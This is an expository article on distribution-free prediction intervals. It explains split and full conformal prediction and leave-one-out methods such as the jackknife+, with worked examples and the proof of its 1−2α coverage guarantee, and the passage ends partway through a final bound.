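# Jackknife+ and leave-one-out prediction intervals, with training data from one or several environments

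## Prediction intervals and the assumption of exchangeable data

A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data and a new input, that should contain the unobserved response for that input. If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days, the interval might run from three to nine days, with a stated rate, say 90%, at which such intervals contain the actual response. Unlike a confidence interval for an average, a prediction interval concerns a single outcome. With enough data, we can estimate the average stay of such patients as precisely as we like, but individual stays still vary around that average, and the prediction interval has to account for this variation.

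Textbook prediction intervals for linear regression assume that the response is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise of constant size. When that is false, the intervals can be much wider than necessary. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, simulated data with heavy-tailed noise whose size varied with the inputs. At a 90% target, the textbook intervals contained 94% of new responses with an average length of 33.9, while a method without those assumptions contained 90% with an average length of 20.6. The textbook intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation where the linear model was true, with 490 inputs and only 500 training points, they contained 87% of new responses.

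Leave-one-out methods build prediction intervals by refitting a model many times, each time without one data point or one group of data, and using the errors on the left-out data to estimate how far off the next prediction may be. They treat the model as a black box. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) introduced one version, the jackknife+, which has a coverage guarantee for any model and any data distribution, as long as the data are exchangeable. The guarantee follows from a short counting argument about ranks.

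### What the interval promises

Write the training data as pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) of inputs and responses, and the new case, or test point, as (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁), where only the input Xₙ₊₁ is available. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the share of misses to aim for, and wants an interval C(Xₙ₊₁) with

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the coverage, which averages over the randomness in both the training data and the test point. If a thousand analysts each collected their own training set, built an interval and checked it against one new case, then with α = 0.1, about 900 or more of the intervals should contain the new response.

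This guarantee is only an average. An analyst makes many predictions from one training set, and an unlucky training set can give intervals that miss far more than 10% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't ensure 90% coverage for any particular kind of case. If nine patients in ten are routine and one is complicated, intervals that always contain the outcome for routine patients and never for complicated ones have 90% coverage.

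One would like coverage at every input, but no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact value has positive probability. Any method that guarantees coverage at each input, for every data distribution, must then return an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1−α, even on smooth, well-behaved data. A finite sample almost surely contains no observation at the exact value x. The response could be a million at x and nowhere else, and the training data would look the same, so a method that guarantees coverage at x must allow for a million, and for every other value too. The difficulty goes away if the inputs fall into a modest number of groups with plenty of data in each, since one can then build the interval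 separately for each group. Below, coverage means the average over training data and test point, unless another average is named.

### Why errors on the training data are too small

Lei and colleagues warn that the naive prediction interval "can grossly undercover". To build this interval, we fit the model f̂ to all the data and use a high quantile of the absolute errors |Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ)| on those same data as the margin. For a 90% interval, the margin is the error that 90% of the training points stay below. This margin can be too small because the fitting procedure chose f̂ to make these errors small, partly by fitting noise that will be different in the next response.

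Linear regression illustrates the size of the effect. Barber and colleagues ran least squares on n = 100 training points with noise of variance 1, varying the number d of normally distributed inputs from 5 to 200. For d = 50, standard formulas give an average squared error of 1 − d/n = 0.5 on the training points and 1 + d/(n − d − 1), or about 2, on a new point. The typical new error is therefore about twice the typical training error, and an interval built from the training errors to cover 90% of new responses will cover about 60%.

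At d = 100 the model has as many coefficients as data points and can pass through every one of them. The training errors and the margin are then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single number, which has probability zero of equalling a continuous response. Barber and colleagues found that the naive interval had zero width and zero coverage from d = 100 upward. The same problem occurs with methods other than linear models, such as a nearest-neighbour method that predicts the response of the closest training point. It makes no error on its own training data because each point is its own closest neighbour.

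Some models that fit their training data exactly also predict new data well, but their training errors are all zero and so don't indicate how well. The margin has to come from errors that resemble the error on the test point, in the precise sense given by exchangeability.

### Exchangeability and the rank of the test error

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because a name cannot come up twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two values that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The two values are exchangeable because swapping them does not change the distribution, but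 they are not independent, because if the first is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it can still fail. It fails when the data have a trend, so that the newest case differs systematically from the old ones. It also generally fails when the training data come from a few environments, such as hospitals, and the test point comes from a new one.

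Now suppose there are n known errors R₁, …, Rₙ and one unknown error Rₙ₊₁, that of the test point, and that all n+1 are exchangeable. Assume for the moment that no two are equal. Sort them from smallest to largest. Since every ordering is equally likely, the test error is equally likely to be in any of the n+1 places, and the probability that it is among the k smallest is exactly k/(n+1). To make this at least 1−α, take

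k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The sorted list includes the test error, which is unknown, but we can compute a bound from the n known errors alone. The test error is among the k smallest of all n+1 errors exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest known error. If it is among the k smallest, at most k−1 known errors lie below it, so it cannot exceed the k-th smallest known error. Conversely, if it is no larger than the k-th smallest known error, at most k−1 known errors lie below it, so it is among the k smallest overall. Hence, with probability at least 1−α, the test error is no larger than the k-th smallest known error.

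With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8. Suppose the nine known errors, in order, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.7. They divide the line into ten gaps, including the one below 0.3 and the one above 4.7, and before anyone sees the data, the test error is equally likely to land in each. Eight of the ten gaps lie below the eighth smallest error, 3.0. If the model predicts 20, the interval runs from 17 to 23, and the procedure that produced it has exactly 80% coverage.

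Using n+1 instead of n in the formula can change the coverage noticeably. With ten errors, the plain 80% quantile is the eighth smallest error, which gives coverage of only 8/11, about 73%. The corrected rule takes the ninth smallest and gets 9/11, about 82%. With nine errors the two rules agree, since ⌈0.8 × 9⌉ and ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ are both 8. For very small samples, k can exceed the number of errors. With nine errors and a 95% target, k = 10, and the only interval guaranteed to reach that target is the whole line. A finite interval at 95% requires at least 19 errors.

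Ties between errors can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it equals k/(n+1), which exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1). The coverage guarantee does not depend on the shape of the noise or the quality of the model. A bad model has larger errors, so its intervals are wider.

The argument requires the *errors* to be exchangeable, which exchangeable data do not guarantee. The naive interval fails this requirement because the model is trained on the n training points but not on the test point, so the test error tends to be among the largest of the n+1 errors. Fixing this requires treating all n+1 points alike.

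### Split conformal prediction and its price

The simplest repair is to keep some data away from the model. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call the most widely used form of conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a calibration part with n₁ points.
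2. Fit the model f̂ to the training part only.
3. Compute the absolute errors of f̂ on the calibration points, and let q be the ⌈(1−α)(n₁+1)⌉-th smallest.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

The fitted model is a fixed function, and neither the calibration points nor the test point was used to fit it. Because these points are exchangeable, their errors are too, and the rank argument applies directly. The procedure fits the model only once.

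It also gives some protection to an analyst who has only one data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the data are independent draws and there are no ties, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution whose spread shrinks like 1/√n₁. With nine calibration points and α = 0.2, the average coverage is 80%, but the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and about one calibration set in fourteen gives intervals that cover less than 60% of future cases. With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 points. A calibration set of ten or twenty points may therefore satisfy the formal guarantee but still be too small to rely on.

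Calibration needs a decent share of the data, and data used for calibration cannot train the model. This hardly matters when data are plentiful and the relationship is simple to learn. Lei and colleagues prove that split conformal intervals approach the best possible ones if the model converges to the true relationship as data accumulate and the noise is well behaved. With little data, splitting can make the intervals noticeably wider. In their simulation with 100 data points and 10 inputs, splitting in half gave intervals of average length 3.84, against 3.53 for full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration. Under heavy-tailed, uneven noise the lengths were 24.9 and 20.6. In the problem with 500 points and 490 inputs, they had to leave split conformal out of the comparison because 250 points cannot determine 490 coefficients. A different model can reduce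 the difference. When they replaced least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, on the same problem with well-behaved noise, the lengths were nearly equal (3.38 against 3.35).

Because the split is random, two analysts with the same data can get different intervals. As a remedy, Lei and colleagues considered making N splits, building an interval from each at the stricter level α/N, and keeping only the values that all N intervals share. Under fairly general conditions, the result is wider than the interval from a single split, and they advise against it.

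### Full conformal prediction

Another way to treat all points alike is to put the test point into the training set. Its response is unknown, so full conformal prediction tries every candidate. For each possible value y, it adds the pair (Xₙ₊₁, y) to the data, refits the model to all n+1 points and keeps y if the error on the added pair is no larger than the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the other n errors. When y is the true response, the n+1 errors are exchangeable, provided that the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data, so the set contains the true response with probability at least 1−α. The method uses all the training data to fit the model, but it needs one refit for every candidate response at every test point, so 200 candidate values and 100 test points require 20,000 fits. In the ridge regression simulation of Lei and colleagues, full conformal prediction took about a thousand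 times as long as split conformal. Shortcuts exist for a few models, including linear and ridge regression, but Barber and colleagues judge the method "prohibitively expensive in practice" outside such cases. If the model is so flexible that it passes through all n+1 points whatever y is, every error is zero and the method keeps every candidate. The resulting interval is infinitely wide, whereas the naive interval has zero width when the model fits perfectly.

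An option between one fit and 20,000 is to leave out each data point in turn and fit the model to the rest, which takes n fits regardless of the number of test points. Each model is fitted to nearly the full sample, and its error on the omitted point is an out-of-sample error because the fit did not use that point. Can every point be used for both training and calibration in this way while keeping a coverage guarantee?

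## How leave-one-out models are combined into an interval

Leave-one-out prediction intervals existed before any guarantee for them that holds without further assumptions. The basic version is the jackknife. Barber and colleagues trace these intervals to papers on cross-validation from the 1970s. They proposed the jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax together, and both methods use the jackknife's residuals but combine them with different predictions.

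All three methods start with the same n fits. For each training point i, we fit a model f̂₋ᵢ to the other n−1 points and compute its error on the point it did not use, the leave-one-out residual

Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.

The methods also share two ranks, k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ from the counting argument and ℓ = ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The ranks add up to n+1, so the ℓ-th smallest of n numbers is also the k-th largest. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k is 8 and ℓ is 2. If α is below 1/(n+1), k exceeds n and the interval is the whole real line.

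### The jackknife

The jackknife needs one more fit, the full model f̂, which uses all n points. Let q be the k-th smallest residual. The interval at a test input x runs

from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

Once we have q, we can discard the leave-one-out models and keep only f̂ and q. Computing the interval for a new test input then takes one evaluation of f̂, and every interval has the same width.

Lei and colleagues note that jackknife intervals are often shorter than split conformal ones, but have no coverage guarantee in finite samples.

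### One training point too many

The jackknife uses the residuals Rᵢ as a guide to the test error |Yₙ₊₁ − f̂(Xₙ₊₁)|. Each of these is an error on a point that the model was not trained on, but f̂₋ᵢ was trained on n−1 points and f̂ on n. Kim, Xu and Barber give this mismatch as the intuitive reason why the jackknife cannot have a guarantee without further assumptions (*Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, 2020).

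One extra training point can make a black-box model much worse, although it usually matters little and would be expected to help where it does matter. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an extreme example, a fitting procedure that predicts 0 everywhere if it receives an even number of points and 1 everywhere if it receives an odd number. Suppose that every response is 0 and n is odd. Each leave-one-out model is fitted to an even number of points and predicts 0, so all the residuals are zero. The full model is fitted to all n points and predicts 1. The jackknife interval therefore contains only the value 1, so it never contains the response.

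Although nobody would use such a procedure, the example shows that exchangeable data alone do not guarantee the jackknife's coverage. To trust the jackknife, we also have to assume that f̂ and f̂₋ᵢ usually make similar predictions.

### The jackknife+

The jackknife+ avoids this assumption by comparing two errors of the same model. It sets Rᵢ against |Yₙ₊₁ − f̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁)|, the test error of f̂₋ᵢ. This model used neither point i nor the test point. If we swapped the two points, the model would stay the same and the two errors would trade places, so with exchangeable data neither error tends to be the larger one. (As with full conformal prediction, the fitting procedure must ignore the order of the data.)

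To get from this comparison to an interval, it helps to rewrite the jackknife. Adding the same number to every residual does not change their order, so the jackknife's upper end, f̂(x) + q, is the k-th smallest of the n values f̂(x) + Rᵢ. The jackknife+ replaces f̂(x) in the i-th value with f̂₋ᵢ(x), and does the same at the lower end:

- lower end: the ℓ-th smallest of the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ
- upper end: the k-th smallest of the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ

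Each training point contributes an interval, f̂₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ, and the method combines the endpoints of these n intervals. It does not use the full model, though an analyst may still want that model for point predictions. We have to store all n leave-one-out models and their residuals, and for each test input we evaluate every model and sort the lower and upper endpoints separately.

The symmetry holds only for one pair of errors at a time. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), which adapts the method to spotting unusual data points, warns that pairwise symmetry does not make the whole list of errors exchangeable. The test point has n different errors, one under each model, so there is no single test error to rank among the residuals. The rank argument therefore does not apply directly, and the guarantee is coverage of at least 1−2α instead of 1−α.

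*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses an equivalent definition in terms of weights. Each of the n values f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ has weight 1/(n+1), and the remaining 1/(n+1) is on plus infinity. The upper end is the value at which the running total of the weights, counted from the smallest value, first reaches 1−α. With nine points and α = 0.2, each value has weight 0.1, so the total reaches 0.8 at the eighth smallest. The lower end uses the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, counted down from the largest, with the remaining weight on minus infinity. This definition extends easily to training points with unequal weights.

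### The jackknife-minmax

The jackknife-minmax handles predictions and residuals separately. It takes the lowest and the highest leave-one-out prediction at x and extends the range by q on both sides:

from minᵢ f̂₋ᵢ(x) − q to maxᵢ f̂₋ᵢ(x) + q.

We again store and evaluate all n leave-one-out models, but we need only q from the residuals. This interval has guaranteed coverage of 1−α but is usually wider than necessary.

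### One example with all three

In an example with nine training points and a target coverage of 80%, k = 8 and ℓ = 2. The full model predicts 10.0 at the test input, and the leave-one-out models give the following values.

| Point left out | Prediction f̂₋ᵢ(x) | Residual Rᵢ | f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ | f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
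| 4 | 10.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 12.8 |

For the jackknife, we sort the residuals: 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, **2.0**, 2.5. The eighth is 2.0, so the interval is 10.0 ± 2.0, or [8.0, 12.0].

For the jackknife+, we sort each of the last two columns. The lower values are 6.6, **7.8**, 8.1, 8.3, 8.8, 9.0, 9.1, 9.7, 12.3, and the second smallest is 7.8. The upper values are 8.4, 10.7, 10.7, 11.0, 11.2, 11.3, 12.1, **12.8**, 13.7, and the eighth smallest is 12.8. The interval is [7.8, 12.8].

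For the jackknife-minmax, the predictions range from 7.5 to 13.0, and extending this range by 2.0 on each side gives [5.5, 15.0].

Seven of the nine models predict about 10 at x. The prediction is 13.0 without point 7 and 7.5 without point 8, which shows how much it can depend on a single training point. The residuals of these two models are small, 0.7 and 0.9, because a residual measures the error at the left-out point, not at x. The jackknife uses only the residuals from the leave-one-out models, so it would return [8.0, 12.0] even if these two models had predicted 1000 and −1000 at x.

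In the jackknife+, the two deviant models have a limited effect. If both had predicted 10.0, the interval would have been [8.1, 12.1], so together they widen it from 4.0 to 5.0. Moving their predictions further out would not widen it more, because the upper end is the second-largest value in its list, 12.8, however far the largest value rises above its current 13.7. Two deviant models on the same side could move the upper end much further. If models 7 and 8 both predicted 1000, it would be 1000.7. In larger samples, it takes more such models to do this. With 99 points and a 90% target, the upper end is the ninetieth smallest value, so nine arbitrarily high predictions cannot push it beyond the range of the others.

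The jackknife-minmax interval always extends outward from the lowest and highest leave-one-out predictions, so a single model with an unusually low or high prediction widens it at any sample size. In this example, two such models make the interval more than twice as wide as the [7.8, 12.3] it would have been without them.

### What the jackknife+ interval surrounds

The jackknife interval is centred on the full model's prediction, whereas the jackknife+ interval always contains the median of the leave-one-out predictions if α is at most 1/2. Residuals are never negative, so each upper value f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ is at least as large as the prediction f̂₋ᵢ(x). The interval's upper end, which is the k-th smallest upper value, is therefore at least as large as the k-th smallest prediction. For α up to 1/2, k is at least (n+1)/2, so the k-th smallest prediction is at or above the median. A symmetric argument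 shows that the lower end is at or below the median.

The median need not be in the middle of the jackknife+ interval. In the example it is 10.0, and the interval extends 2.2 below it and 2.8 above. The full model's prediction can fall outside the interval. If f̂ had predicted 14.0 with everything else unchanged, the jackknife interval would have been [12.0, 16.0], while the jackknife+ interval would still have ended at 12.8. In the odd-and-even example, the jackknife+ interval is the single value 0, so it excludes the full model's prediction of 1, but it always contains the response.

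The jackknife+ interval always lies inside the jackknife-minmax interval. Each upper value f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ is at most the highest leave-one-out prediction plus Rᵢ. Taking the k-th smallest on both sides shows that the jackknife+ upper end is at most the highest prediction plus q, which is the minmax upper end. The same argument applies to the lower ends. The jackknife interval has no such relation to the other two, since f̂ is not one of the leave-one-out models. With a full-model prediction of 14.0, it would have extended past the minmax limit of 15.0.

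A closely related method, leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, uses the same nine small intervals but may return a set with gaps. It keeps a candidate value if the value lies outside fewer than (1−α)(n+1) of the small intervals, which here means inside at least two. Only the interval of point 9 covers the values between 12.1 and 12.3, so the method drops them and returns [7.8, 12.1] together with [12.3, 12.8]. The jackknife+ interval always contains this set, and here it is [7.8, 12.8], which adds only the values in the gap.

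The jackknife+ interval can also be longer than the smallest interval containing the cross-conformal set. On data about blog posts, Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2019), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, found average widths of 14.67 for the cross-conformal set, 14.73 for the smallest interval containing it and 15.36 for the jackknife+ interval. They recommend cross-conformal prediction because it has the same guarantee and takes nearly the same time to compute. But they chose the setting that made the difference largest, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the two methods often give identical results. An analyst who wants a single interval can therefore use the jackknife+ with little increase in width.

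### Signed residuals for skewed responses

Absolute residuals treat errors in both directions alike. Hospital stays are not like that: many patients leave a little earlier than predicted and a few stay much longer. For such data, Barber and colleagues keep the sign of each residual,

Sᵢ = Yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ),

and divide the miscoverage level into a part α₁ for the lower end and a part α₂ for the upper end, with α₁ + α₂ = α. Both ends now come from the same list of values, f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Sᵢ:

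- lower end: the ⌊α₁(n+1)⌋-th smallest
- upper end: the ⌈(1−α₂)(n+1)⌉-th smallest

The ordinary jackknife also has a signed version, which adds the same quantiles of the Sᵢ to f̂(x). *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) studies this version.

Suppose that in the nine-point example the three largest residuals, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, are positive and the other six are negative. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.1, the ranks are 1 and 9, and the signed jackknife interval is [10.0 − 1.2, 10.0 + 2.5] = [8.8, 12.5]. It is shorter than [8.0, 12.0] and extends further towards the long tail.

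The signed jackknife+ does worse here. Its nine values are 6.6, 8.8, 9.0, 9.1, 9.7, 11.3, 12.1, 12.3 and 12.8, which gives [6.6, 12.8]. Each end gets only half of α, so the interval runs from the smallest value to the largest, and the single outlying prediction of 7.5 determines the lower end. Splitting α evenly also means that a finite interval with a 95% target requires at least 39 points, compared with 19 for absolute residuals.

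Signed residuals also correct for a model that is wrong in a consistent direction. If predictions are always about five units too low, the signed interval shifts up by about five, whereas absolute residuals would extend the interval by about five on both sides. The signed interval can therefore lie entirely above the leave-one-out predictions, so it may not contain their median.

The worst-case guarantee is the same as for absolute residuals, however α is split between the tails, as long as the analyst fixes the split in advance. A hospital that only wants to know how long a bed may stay occupied could put nearly all of α in the upper tail and do without a lower limit. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) applies the signed version to polynomial approximations of expensive computer simulations, where training data are scarce.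 It uses α/2 in each tail because the best uneven split depends on the distribution of the residuals and would need manual tuning.

### Quantile regression for uneven noise

None of these versions adapts well to noise that varies with the input. The jackknife interval is equally wide for every patient, and the width of the jackknife+ interval varies only because the leave-one-out predictions are more spread out at some inputs than at others. If routine patients have predictable stays and complicated ones do not, we would like the intervals to be shorter for the routine patients.

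Quantile regression estimates a low and a high quantile of the response at each input, instead of its average. The two estimates form a band whose width can vary with the noise, but the band is not guaranteed to have the right coverage. Romano and colleagues combined quantile regression with split conformal prediction in 2019 to correct the coverage, and Gupta and colleagues extend this correction to the jackknife+.

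Let L₋ᵢ and U₋ᵢ be the lower and upper quantile models, fitted without point i. The residual gives way to a score,

Eᵢ = max(L₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ, Yᵢ − U₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)).

If the band for a patient runs from 4 to 9 days and the stay lasts 11, the score is 2, the distance by which the response falls outside. If the stay lasts 6 days, the score is −2, because the response is inside the band and 2 days from the nearest edge. The interval at x then follows the jackknife+ pattern:

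- lower end: the ℓ-th smallest of the values L₋ᵢ(x) − Eᵢ
- upper end: the k-th smallest of the values U₋ᵢ(x) + Eᵢ

Bands that are generally too narrow produce positive scores, which widen the interval, and bands that are too wide produce negative scores, which shrink it.

Negative scores, which never occur with absolute residuals, can make a band empty. If the band at x runs from 5 to 8 and the score is −2, the shrunken band would have to run from 7 to 6. This happens whenever the score is negative and larger in size than half the band's width. Gupta and colleagues leave such points out of both lists but keep the rank ℓ unchanged. The interval's lower end is the ℓ-th smallest of the remaining lower values, and its upper end is the ℓ-th largest of the remaining upper values. If fewer than ℓ points remain, the method returns an empty set. The 1−2α guarantee still holds because an empty band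 contains no candidate value and so could not have supported any.

*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) includes another way to adjust the band. This variant also fits the median and moves each edge in proportion to its distance from the median, so a lopsided band stays lopsided as it grows.

Quantile scores narrow the intervals more on some data sets than on others. Gupta and colleagues compared them with absolute residuals on six public data sets, using random forests (averages of many decision trees), 768 training points and a 90% coverage target. They scored each left-out point using only the trees that had not trained on it, and combined the scores by the cross-conformal rule. Quantile scores made the prediction sets 42% narrower on average for the blog data, but only 3% narrower for the concrete-strength data. Coverage was between 91% and 93%.

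The 20% and 80% quantiles worked well for the 90% target, even though a perfectly estimated band between them would contain only 60% of responses. The scores widen the band to make up the difference. A poor choice of quantiles doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can make the intervals much wider.

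## Why the jackknife+ guarantees coverage of 1−2α

The simple rank argument does not apply to the jackknife+, because the test point has a different error under each leave-one-out model. Barber and colleagues instead prove the guarantee by comparing every pair of data points, including the test point, as in a tournament where the point with the larger error wins. If the jackknife+ interval misses the response, the test point must have won nearly all its comparisons, and only a limited number of points can do that.

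### The tournament

Suppose we know the test response, so that we have n+1 complete data points. For each pair of points i and j, we fit a model to the other n−1 points and compute its error Rᵢⱼ on point i and its error Rⱼᵢ on point j. We say that point i beats point j if Rᵢⱼ > Rⱼᵢ.

In practice we fit only n of these n(n+1)/2 models, the ones where j is the test point. Each is trained on all the training points except i, so it is f̂₋ᵢ, and its error on point i is the leave-one-out residual Rᵢ. We can't fit a model that leaves out two training points, because its training data would include the unknown test response. The proof only needs such models to exist in principle.

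A point is *strange* if it beats at least (1−α)(n+1) others. Since wins are whole numbers, a strange point has at least k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ wins, where k is the same number that defines the interval's upper end. A strange point is harder to predict than nearly all the others.

### A miss means that the test point is strange

If the response lies above the jackknife+ interval, it exceeds at least k of the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ, because the upper end of the interval is the k-th smallest of them. For each such i, the error of f̂₋ᵢ on the test point is larger than Rᵢ, so the test point beats point i. The test point therefore has at least k wins and is strange. If the response lies below the interval, the same argument works with f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ.

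In the nine-point example with α = 0.2, k was 8 and the jackknife+ interval was [7.8, 12.8]. A response of 13.0 lies outside the small interval f̂₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ of every training point except point 7, whose interval runs from 12.3 to 13.7. With that response, the test point would beat the other eight training points and therefore be strange.

The jackknife+ interval can contain the response even when the test point is strange. For example, a response of 12.2 would also beat eight points, seven from above and point 7 from below, but the interval contains it. Cross-conformal prediction excludes exactly the values that would make the test point strange, including the gap between 12.1 and 12.3, so the proof covers that method too. The jackknife+ interval includes that gap, so its coverage can be slightly higher.

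### How many points can be strange

Each point plays n games. A strange point wins at least k of them, so it fails to win at most n − k = ℓ − 1, where ℓ = ⌊α(n+1)⌋ is the rank that defines the interval's lower end.

Let s be the number of strange points. They play s(s−1)/2 games among themselves, and in each of these games at least one strange point fails to win. Since each of the s points can fail to win at most ℓ − 1 times,

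s(s−1)/2 ≤ s(ℓ−1).

Dividing by s and rearranging gives

s ≤ 2ℓ − 1 ≤ 2α(n+1) − 1.

This holds for any data and any fitting procedure because it is true of any tournament. Barber and colleagues trace it to a theorem in H. G. Landau's 1953 paper on dominance in animal societies.

### Why the test point is rarely strange

Exchangeability turns the count into a probability. Take the n+1 data points as given and shuffle their order, so that any of them may end up as the test point. The model for a pair of points depends only on which points remain, provided that the fitting procedure ignores their order. Shuffling therefore doesn't change who beats whom, and the same points stay strange. The test point is equally likely to be any of the n+1 points, and at most 2ℓ − 1 of them are strange, so

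P(miss) ≤ P(the test point is strange) ≤ (2ℓ−1)/(n+1) < 2α.

Coverage is therefore at least 1−2α, and the count gives a bound that is higher by at least 1/(n+1). With 99 training points and a 90% target, ℓ is 10, so at most 19 of the 100 points are strange and coverage is at least 81%.

For signed residuals, we run a separate tournament for each tail. In the upper-tail tournament, point i beats point j if i's signed error is larger. The response lies above the interval with probability less than 2α₂ and below it with probability less than 2α₁. Since α₁ + α₂ = α, it lies outside the interval with probability less than 2α.

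The proof requires only that the two points in each game have the same role in fitting the model and that the order of the other points doesn't matter. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, use this fact to give a coverage guarantee for shortcuts to full conformal prediction. One common shortcut fits models only for a grid of candidate responses and rounds every other candidate to the nearest grid value. The model is then trained on a rounded response for the test point but exact responses for the training points, so the guarantee for full conformal prediction no longer applies. In the modified version, the game between training point i and the test point uses a model fitted with both their responses rounded. The method keeps a candidate if the test point wins fewer than (1−α)(n+1) games, and coverage is again at least 1−2α.

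They tested this and three other shortcuts in simulations with 100 training points and a 90% target. As the number of inputs approached 100, coverage fell far below the target without the repair but stayed close to it with the repair. On a diabetes data set, where rounding already worked well, the repair raised coverage from 88.8% to 90.1% and made the prediction sets about 2% longer. The repair generally multiplies the amount of computation by n.

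### Where the factor 2 comes from

With nine training points, one test point and α = 0.2, a point is strange if it wins at least eight of its nine games. If we could rank all ten points by a single error each, the top point would win nine games, the next would win eight, and no other point would reach eight. Only two of the ten points would be strange, so coverage would be at least 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that full conformal prediction works like this, because it uses one model to compute a single error for each point.

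In the jackknife+ tournament, a point's error depends on its opponent, because each game has its own model. Three points A, B and C can therefore beat each other in a cycle:

| Points left out | Errors | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 2, B: 1 | A |
| B and C | B: 2, C: 1 | B |
| C and A | C: 2, A: 1 | C |

If all three also beat the other seven points, each has 7 + 1 = 8 wins, so all three are strange. The counting bound allows at most 2 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 3 strange points, so guaranteed coverage is 70%, not 80%.

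We can build data and a fitting procedure that give exactly 70%. Let the responses of A, B and C be 10 and those of the seven easy points be 0. The data are always these ten points in random order, so they are exchangeable but not independent. The fitting procedure recognises which two points are missing and predicts as follows:

- If two of A, B and C are missing, it predicts 8 for the one that should win according to the table and 9 for the other.
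- If one of A, B and C is missing together with an easy point, it predicts 9 for the hard point and 0 for the easy one.
- If two easy points are missing, it predicts 0 for both.

Suppose A is the test point. The model without B predicts 8 for A and has a residual of 1, so its upper value is 9. The model without C predicts 9 and has a residual of 2, so its upper value is 11. Each of the seven models without an easy point predicts 9 and has a residual of 0, so its upper value is also 9. The eighth smallest upper value is 9, so the interval ends there and misses the response of 10. By symmetry, the method also misses when B or C is the test point. It covers the seven easy points because every model predicts their response exactly.

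The same pattern works for larger samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues arrange 2ℓ − 1 points in a circle, where each point beats the next ℓ − 1 and every point outside the circle. With 100 points and α = 0.1, the circle has 19 points. Each beats 9 others in the circle and the 81 outside it, for exactly the required 90 wins. In a single ranking, at most ten points could have at least 90 wins. So for data in random order, no general upper bound on the probability of a miss can be lower than (2ℓ−1)/(n+1).

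These cycles can occur only if a point's error changes with its opponent. If the error hardly changed, the points would nearly form a single ranking. This is why coverage is usually near 1−α when the model is stable, meaning that removing one training point rarely changes its predictions by much.

A factor of 2 also appears in an older analysis of cross-conformal prediction with several folds, where each fold is a group of points left out together. Each fold gives a p-value for a candidate response, based on how many errors in the fold are at least as large as the candidate's, and the method essentially averages these p-values. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, notes that we have to multiply such an average by 2 to make it a valid p-value. For example, if U is uniform between 0 and 1, then U and 1−U are both valid p-values, but their average is always 0.5. A valid p-value would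 be at most 0.5 with probability no more than 0.5, and this average is at most 0.5 with probability 1. The averaging argument gives useful guarantees when there are few folds with many points each. In the leave-one-out case, where each fold has a single point, its guarantee is empty, so we need the tournament argument instead.

### Independent data do not remove the factor

The ten-point example relies on a fixed set of data in random order. Would independent draws from one distribution be safer? Barber and colleagues prove that they would not, at least in very large samples. For any α up to 1/2, there are a distribution and a fitting procedure for which the coverage of the jackknife+ is at most

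1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n).

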